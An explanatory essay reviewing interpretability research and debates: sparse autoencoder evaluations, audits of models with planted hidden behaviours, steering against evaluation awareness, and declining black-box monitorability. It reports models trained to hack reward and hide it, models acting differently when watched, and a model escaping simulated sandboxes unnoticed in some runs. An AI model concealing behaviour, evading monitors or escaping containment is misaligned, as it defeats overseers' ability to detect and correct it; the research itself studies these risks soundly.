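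The team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning work on understanding and improving SAEs. It kept SAEs as a tool and still wanted others to study their limitations. It planned to do other interpretability research instead, such as comparing the insides of different models and studying models that researchers had trained to deceive. It said that this experiment alone would not have justified the decision, and cited failures by other groups and known flaws in SAEs. Later, the team changed its strategy more broadly, and Hendrycks and Hiscott used the result to argue against mechanistic interpretability in general.

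### More datasets, and nearly random features

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader study in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They compared SAE probes with five standard methods, including logistic regression, the usual kind of linear probe, on 113 datasets. Each dataset had a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline had made the front page. In most of the tests, they asked whether a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on held-out data would get better final results if SAE probes were added to the options.

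With plenty of clean data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets and done slightly worse on average. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried four harder conditions, where they expected SAEs to have an advantage:

- very little training data, down to two examples;
- lopsided data, with one answer as rare as 5%;
- wrong labels, for up to half of the examples;
- changed inputs, such as text in another language (eight datasets).

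SAEs gave no average improvement in any of them. A sensible-looking feature can be misleading. In one failure, a feature for the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after the text was translated into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used every token of a prompt rather than just the last. Kantamneni and colleagues at first found something similar: their SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token, and on 19.6% when only the SAE probes could use the whole prompt. The figure fell to 8.7% once they built a good baseline that could also use the whole prompt, which means more than half of the apparent wins had come from a weak baseline.

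The researchers did find a feature for ungrammatical sentences that exposed mistakes in a well-known grammar dataset. An ordinary probe could also find such mistakes, although the SAE feature did considerably better on the mislabelled sentences. They describe the study as one data point about SAEs, not a case against the whole approach.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, got around the lack of a true list of features by making one up. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, using the formula

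**x** = Σ *bᵢ cᵢ* **f***ᵢ*

where **f***ᵢ* is the direction of feature *i* in a 100-dimensional space, *bᵢ* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and *cᵢ* is its strength. About 20 features were present at a time. Korznikov and colleagues gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct average number present.

In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, four SAE designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, which is decent by the usual standards. But three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and it recovered 99.9% in an easier version with equally common features, so SAEs don't always miss most features. All four designs mostly found the most common features. This is a problem for safety because a feature connected with a hidden trigger would probably be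 rare.

They also trained SAEs on real language models while holding some parts of the SAEs at or near random values. If the standard tests of SAEs measure real learning, these versions should do much worse than ordinary SAEs. The best of them scored close to ordinary SAEs on how easily a language model could describe their features (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting concepts with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72), and on editing one fact without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72).

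Calling that version "random" is a little strong, though, because its feature directions could turn up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points, which leaves considerable room to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to about 0.6, and in one design the share of variation accounted for dropped from 0.85 to 0.58. The concept detection score barely fell, so the experiment discredits that test most. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match a given concept by luck, much as Casper had said of circuits. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

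### What a linear probe's win counts against

Looking inside models can still be useful despite DeepMind's negative result with SAEs. A linear probe also reads activations, and it was almost perfect. Smith and colleagues thought that developers could already use such probes in many ways to monitor their most advanced models with little compute. The experiment is a reason to train fewer SAEs and, if anything, to monitor activations more.

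The result is less encouraging for mechanistic interpretability in the strict sense. A probe sorts prompts without explaining how the model computes anything, and its user never has to look at the direction it found. If a probe is good enough, this task did not require explanation, roughly as Segerie had predicted. The experiment also compared two ways of reading activations, without testing either against a black-box method. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a separate study of 500 concepts in which asking a language model whether a text contained a concept also beat SAEs.

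Probes have their own limitation, because they need labelled examples. DeepMind had thousands of harmful prompts, but nobody has a collection of confirmed cases of deceptive alignment that arose naturally, so Segerie's question about probes trained on artificial cases remains open. Researchers also can't label examples of problems that nobody has thought of.

### Finding concepts that nobody has named

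Peng and colleagues defend SAEs as a way to discover which concepts matter. In the tests that SAEs lost, researchers chose a concept in advance and used the SAE to detect it or steer with it. Peng and colleagues expect SAEs to lose such tests, because an SAE's version of the activations contains less information than the activations themselves. They see more promise in discovery. For example, SAEs have suggested what kinds of headline attract readers, and people can then label headlines to check these suggestions. An unreliable feature does less harm here because the check will expose it. But checking can't reveal features that the SAE never learned, and Korznikov and colleagues' results suggest there could be many.

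Direct comparisons of SAEs with other methods have had mixed results. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) fed texts into a "reader" model and used its SAE features to label what the texts contained. To test this, they hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method found the combinations, while a language model asked to look for correlations found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts. The SAE method also found bigger differences between the answers of different chatbots than language-model methods did, and those methods cost two to eight times as much. It found, for example, that Grok-4 cleared up ambiguities in questions more often than nine other models.

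Two months later, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, improved the language-model method and found that it did about as well as SAEs at spotting differences between models. Its descriptions were about as interesting as the SAE method's and usually more abstract. For example, it reported that a new version of Gemini used more tables, while the SAE method reported more of the "pipe" and hyphen characters that make up tables. Only the language-model method detected that a model trained on risky financial advice gave much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. The SAE method was better at picking up small details like mathematical notation. Kempf and colleagues did not repeat the cost comparison or the hidden-correlation test, so their results do not challenge the advantages Jiang and colleagues reported there.

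Both studies used SAEs to analyse the text that models had written, not the models' internals. This mattered when Kempf and colleagues studied a model trained to assume its user was a woman. Neither method discovered the assumption, because it rarely affected the model's answers. Kempf and colleagues thought that access to the model's internals might have revealed it. A deceptive model would pose the same problem, so the most important studies for safety are those that look for secrets inside the model.

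### Auditing models with planted secrets

In March 2025, the same month as DeepMind's result, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they had trained a language model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used to train it, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the model. The three that succeeded had its training data and its weights, which let them study its activations. Between them, they used SAEs, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to make the model reveal what it was hiding. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and failed.

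This showed that SAEs can be part of a successful audit, but not that they were necessary, since the winning teams also had the training data. Later work on the same model helps to separate the effect of interpretability tools from that of access to the training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's method for translating activations into English. One model writes a description of an activation, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and both are trained to make the rebuilt version close to the original. AI agents with this tool found the root cause of the audited model's behaviour more often than agents with the baseline tools, and could do so without the model's training data.

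The tool also helped trace a fault that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led Anthropic to training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not. The result is closer to what Casper had asked for than anything in Anthropic's 2024 SAE paper, although searching the training data for Russian might have worked too. The descriptions can be wrong. For example, one might include a false claim that a text about a dynasty mentions a particular king. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes more than details, and trust claims more when they recur across neighbouring tokens.

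One model is a small sample, but *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes 56, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, using documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The method that explicitly penalised confessions produced more secretive models. An AI agent investigated each model with various tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

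With nothing but ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools were black-box ones in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts. For example, one got the model to continue raw text outside the chat format, and raised the success rate to 58.0%. Steering models towards honesty lowered it to 22.3%, partly because the steered models confessed to things they hadn't done. The five interpretability tools, including SAEs, helped only on the easiest models:

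| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confessing | Average effect of interpretability tools |
|---|---|---:|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | Under 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

On the models in the last row, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points, so the black-box methods also lost nearly all of their advantage. They kept it on the models in the third row, where the text-continuation tool reached 82.6%, but asking for raw text works especially well on a model that learned its secret from documents.

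The agent was also responsible for some of the failures. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. With SAEs, the agent detected one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1, but with two of the black-box tools it did so in 15. Sheshadri and colleagues used a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the agent, and think that better agents may get more out of the tools. Even so, *AuditBench* is the broadest comparison of its kind covered here, and its results favour black-box methods.

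### Steering models that suspect a test

The case for using interpretability is stronger when a model detects signs that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. Researchers can find the direction in the model's activations that corresponds to evaluation awareness and steer the model away from it.

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested the effect of steering against features related to evaluations. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, these features had become more active over the later stages of training. Steering against them made the model mention being tested less often, and sometimes made it misbehave more. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports that one measure of misalignment rose from 0% to 8%. Anthropic has run similar tests on a later model, including ones for deception and sycophancy. In 2026, suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos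 Preview increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in other recent models.

This is useful information that the ordinary tests had missed, but it does little to strengthen the case for SAEs. Anthropic also got steering directions by comparing activations on pairs of statements, such as one calling a scenario fictional and one calling it real. This method requires neither an SAE nor an explanation of how the model works out that it is in a test.

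The results are also hard to interpret, because steering can damage a model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that steering affected open models differently, and that strong steering made one of them return empty answers. Some of Claude's extra misbehaviour could therefore be a side effect of steering. To check, researchers would need to steer the model equally strongly in an unrelated direction. The alternative to steering is to make the tests more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that this reduces the suspicion visible in Claude's activations, although they needed an interpretability tool to see the reduction.

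## Two arguments of 2025: Neel Nanda on reliability, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott on complexity

Dario Amodei wanted interpretability to do much more than outperform linear probes. In April 2025, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he called for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably reveal whether a model tends to lie or seek power, where jailbreaks could get through, and what it is good and bad at. Developers would use it as doctors use an MRI, finding a problem, treating it with further training and scanning again.

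Amodei thought a model's behaviour was poor evidence of its honesty. He compared relying on it to asking people whether they are terrorists, where you might learn something from how they answer but wouldn't depend on it. His optimism came mostly from recent work on circuits. In one circuit, used when a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce Austin. Researchers had found only a few circuits, by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

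He would "bet strongly" on a reliable scan within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to use interpretability to detect most model problems by 2027. But he thought AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. By his own dates, the scan might well come too late, so he wanted more people to work on it and hoped export controls on chips would allow another year or two for the work. Two critical essays followed in May.

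### Nanda on reliability

In May 2025 Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, argued against his own earlier belief that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. (He first presented his essay as a rebuttal of Amodei, but corrected it after noticing that Amodei had not gone quite that far.) Nanda argued that people see that a clever model could fool any test of its behaviour and conclude that they have to look inside, without asking whether the tools for looking inside might also be inadequate.

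Nanda used "highly reliable" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doubted that interpretability would reach that level, because its tools make errors and nobody has a true account of a model's concepts to check the results against. An auditor looking for deception also has to show that it is absent. If the search finds nothing, the model may be honest or the auditor may have missed something, and it isn't clear how much of the model the auditor would have to understand to rule out the second possibility. These problems would exist even if models never tried to hide their thoughts.

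Black-box methods have their own weakness, since models can often tell when someone is testing them. Nanda therefore recommended a layered defence, with interpretability as one layer. Layers help most when they fail in different cases. Two monitors that each miss 10% of dangerous actions will together miss only 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10% if they miss the same actions. Nanda hoped that reading activations would at least fail in different cases from reading outputs.

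He thought people underrated black-box methods. Testers could question many copies of a model separately and look for contradictions, or edit its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) so that it proceeds as if it had concluded it was not being tested. For the first very powerful systems, he expected chain-of-thought monitoring to yield benefits more easily than interpretability.

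Nanda was still optimistic about his field. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said he had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be "an incredibly big deal" to seeing a high chance that it would be a "medium big deal". He compared a guarantee that a model isn't deceptive to a guarantee that a particular person will never betray you. He had changed his mind in favour of linear probes, partly because DeepMind's test on harmful requests had shown that a jailbroken model still represented the request as harmful, even though this no longer led it to refuse. A probe can detect that representation directly. However, people had had little opportunity to attack probes, so the probes' near-perfect scores don't show how well they would work against determined opponents.

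### Replies to Nanda

The most ambitious reply proposed a way to avoid having to prove a negative. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. Nanda agreed that this might help, but worried that an explanation could preserve more of the model's information than its readers realised. An SAE, for example, preserves the exact strength of each feature, and those numbers might contain information missing from the feature's label. Another commenter had never seen an explanation account for more than 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it covered. The proposal would therefore require interpretability to be far more advanced than it is now.

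A more practical reply was that black-box methods may look better in experiments than they would on real products. Companies put much more effort into making their models sound friendly and honest than researchers do when they plant secrets in test models, and a real product's internals might be a more accurate guide than its answers. When *AuditBench* trained models not to confess, the black-box tools lost most of their advantage on one group of models, but the interpretability tools didn't help there either.

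One AI control researcher, who works on safeguards meant to hold even if a model is hostile, agreed with most of Nanda's argument but didn't share his hopes for the chain of thought. The researcher thought dangerous models might well reason in a form that people can't read.

### Black-box monitoring in late 2026

By late 2026 there was evidence for this worry. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI oversight might change. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which published the report, then tracked the problem in its tests of unreleased models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model were weakening, some faster than expected.

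One of these properties is that models need to write their reasoning down. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Nanda had expected models to need the chain of thought for tasks at the edge of their ability. That may still be true, but they can now do much harder tasks without it. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to sustain this over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no figures on how often models leave topics out in ordinary use.

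Another test used a monitor that saw only a model's actions. The models tried to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what a program can do. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused in the other 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The test used a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

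According to 凤凰网, AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored, so good behaviour under observation is weak evidence of what a model would do unobserved.

These results support Nanda's claim that black-box methods can't be highly reliable, but weaken his reason for putting chain-of-thought monitoring ahead of interpretability. Although they don't make interpretability more accurate, they make an imperfect tool for reading activations more useful, particularly if it can reveal that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with Claude Opus 4.6.

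### Hendrycks and Hiscott on complexity

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), published by AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott raised the more basic objection that the field studies models at the wrong scale. A modern network is a complex system, with huge numbers of parts that affect one another weakly and together have properties none of them has alone. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should work from the top down, as meteorologists and most psychologists do. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron.

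They add that people often can't explain their own decisions, such as why they parked in one space and not the next. But this is a limit on introspection. Interpretability researchers don't have to rely on a model's explanations of itself, because they can record every number in it, change some of them and run it again. Potts makes a similar point in reply to people who think networks are too complex to explain. Networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists still try to understand.

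The comparison with weather is stronger, but it doesn't show which level researchers should study. Features and circuits are already well above single neurons. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to Segerie, even uses the importance of scale to defend the field. Engineers can work out whether a bridge will stand without studying its crystal structure, because the small details affect the bridge only through a few large-scale quantities. If networks work similarly, deception would be a large-scale behaviour, and a tool might check each token for it using little compute, without explaining every neuron. The author calls this a "plausible myth" and doesn't claim that it is more likely than not. This possibility is enough to answer someone who thinks interpretability can't work, but it isn't evidence that interpretability will work.

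### How long can an explanation be?

Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that an advanced model can be compressed into an explanation a person could grasp. The model takes up terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind, or less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. If that were possible, they argue, such a large model would hardly have been necessary. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising pedestrians, people would have solved the problem long ago.

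Ryan Greenblatt had estimated the length of a good explanation in 2023, in a comment on Segerie's post. He thought it could be at most about 1,000 times shorter than the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, the calculation runs:

10¹² parameters ÷ 1,000 ≈ 10⁹ bits, and 10⁹ bits ÷ 10 bits per word = 10⁸ words

That is 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. Reading it at 250 words a minute would take more than three years as a full-time job. This length is a minimum, because the figures work out to one bit per parameter and models usually use more.

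Nobody could keep all that in mind, but an explanation that large can still be useful. Greenblatt imagined researchers explaining each part separately and then combining the explanations into something they could query. Programmers treat large software projects in much the same way. AI systems could do a lot of the reading, as they already do when they label SAE features, though people would then have to trust those systems. The greater difficulty is the quality of the explanations. Greenblatt wanted the explanation of almost any randomly chosen part to account for 90% of what training had put into it. He guessed that the well-known study of curve detectors accounted for less than 10%.

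Explanations of particular faults can also be short. Anthropic explained in a sentence or two why Claude sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Amodei's scan would likewise produce diagnoses, not a summary of everything the model knows. The compression argument rules out a short explanation of a whole model, which neither of these requires.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about edge cases is harder to answer. Much of a model's complexity handles situations that no simple rule covers. A simplified account loses those situations first, and they are often the dangerous ones. In a later experiment with artificial features, Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs mostly found the common features and missed the rare ones, which fits this argument well. The argument is a good reason not to certify a model as safe because its explanation looks harmless. But it applies just as much to the top-down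 methods that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer, which also summarise many numbers with a few patterns.

### Five disappointments and an alternative

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. They describe five lines of work that caused excitement and then disappointed:

| Line of work | What went wrong | What researchers were studying |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Neurons responded to unrelated things, and typical images were hard to name | Single neurons |
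| Saliency maps, which highlight the important parts of an input | Some maps barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the model | The input |
| Neurons in the language model BERT | A neuron's apparent meaning vanished on another dataset | Single neurons |
| Circuit analysis of DeepMind's Chinchilla | It took months, and the explanation held up less well when the task's format changed | A circuit |
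| SAEs | They lost to a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests | Features |

Of the examples on the list, only the work on Chinchilla is circuits research in the full sense. Saliency maps show which parts of an image mattered but don't explain what the network did with them, so they aren't mechanistic by the usual definition. The baseline that beat SAEs also used the model's activations. The list is therefore better evidence that interpretability researchers get excited too early than that models lack mechanisms people can understand.

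Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns on mechanistic interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". Potts disagrees, arguing that interpretability in general has produced useful results. He cites the state space models that drew on induction heads, a 2013 method that helped its inventors build a leading image classifier, and the discovery of "register tokens", which improved image models. He thinks giving up on theory in AI would be like epidemiologists deciding they didn't need genetics.

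On safety, though, Potts largely agrees with the critics. His example is the version of GPT-4o that flattered users to an extreme degree in 2025. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis and fixed it by changing the training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find or fix the problem. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely on massive adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail. He even advises the field to "diversify away from AI safety".

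As an alternative, Hendrycks and Hiscott propose representation engineering, which reads and alters patterns of activity across many neurons without first explaining neurons or circuits. Hendrycks helped develop the method, and he and Hiscott report using it to make models more honest and more resistant to attacks, remove dangerous knowledge and change a model's values. Segerie also came to think it might offer better control than he had expected. But it isn't dependable either, since steering models towards honesty made the *AuditBench* agent less successful.

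Representation engineering has a lot in common with the probes and steering that Nanda favours, so part of this dispute is over definitions. Nanda defines mechanistic interpretability as using a model's internals to understand it, which covers much of representation engineering. Greenblatt reserves the term for work that builds up from small components, and thinks top-down methods have a clearer path to usefulness. Nanda and Hendrycks agree on quite a lot if we use Greenblatt's definition.

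They still disagree about how many resources mechanistic work should get. Hendrycks and Hiscott would give it less and plan on the assumption that it will fail, though they don't want all of it to stop. Nanda warned against cutting back on a massive scale. Hendrycks and Hiscott also reinterpret Amodei's analogy of an "MRI for AI". An MRI scan shows which areas of the brain are active without tracing thoughts neuron by neuron, so they think the AI equivalent would be a top-down tool.

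### The pragmatic turn

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team had moved over the past year from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". They would work directly on problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and measure their progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can test today and which stand in for what they will need later. For example, if they want future models not to realise that they are being tested, they can try to achieve this with a current model.

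The team also adopted a rule it calls "method minimalism". Researchers begin with simple methods such as prompting, probing and steering, and try complicated ones only if those fail. Projects therefore start with the kind of baselines Casper demanded.

Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December talk, explained the change with two examples. The first was Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from evaluation awareness. By his account, attempts at near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to that work. The second was his own team's work on SAEs. He thought the team had learned little in the first half of 2024, when it judged SAEs by how well they reconstructed activations. It learned more from practical tasks, which led Nanda to much the same view as Peng and colleagues, that SAEs are better for discovery than for detecting a chosen concept. Team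 members can still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they should look for a task that shows whether they have found anything true and useful.

A commenter on the announcement objected that research chosen this way will miss the biggest discoveries, because nobody can predict their effects. The commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to justify their work in advance by its effects within ten years. Ngo had said much the same to Segerie. But Newton and Darwin are famous because their ideas worked, so the example doesn't show how often research driven by curiosity succeeds. It does show a drawback of the two-week limit, since some ideas take much longer to produce anything that a task could measure.

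Another critic thought proponents of the pragmatic approach would sacrifice understanding without admitting it. Working with a model's internals takes extra effort, but the results have to compete with those of black-box methods, so the projects that survive will be the ones that improve a score, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. The critic cited Anthropic's method for turning activations into English. Nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given description, and the description may include thoughts the model never had. These flaws are serious if the aim is to explain a mechanism, but they matter less to an investigator who uses the description as a lead and checks it some other way, as Anthropic did with the Russian answers.

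Anthropic has since made a similar change. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had historically tried to fully understand networks by breaking them into parts. Over the past year, it had shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now wants to catch misaligned thinking that models don't put into words, trace unwanted behaviour to its causes, and understand how the effects of training generalise. It also studies models at several levels of abstraction, which is closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott wanted.

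One reason for the shift is the decline of black-box monitoring. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that models have caused real incidents, including attacks on outside computer systems. Investigators want to know what the model was thinking, which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability.

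Basic reverse-engineering also continues at Anthropic. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studied a one-layer network. Superposition squeezes many connections into a small space, which creates strong links between unrelated features. Someone reading the weights could easily mistake these links for part of a circuit. If researchers could reliably identify them, they might be able to remove them and see the circuits the model actually uses.
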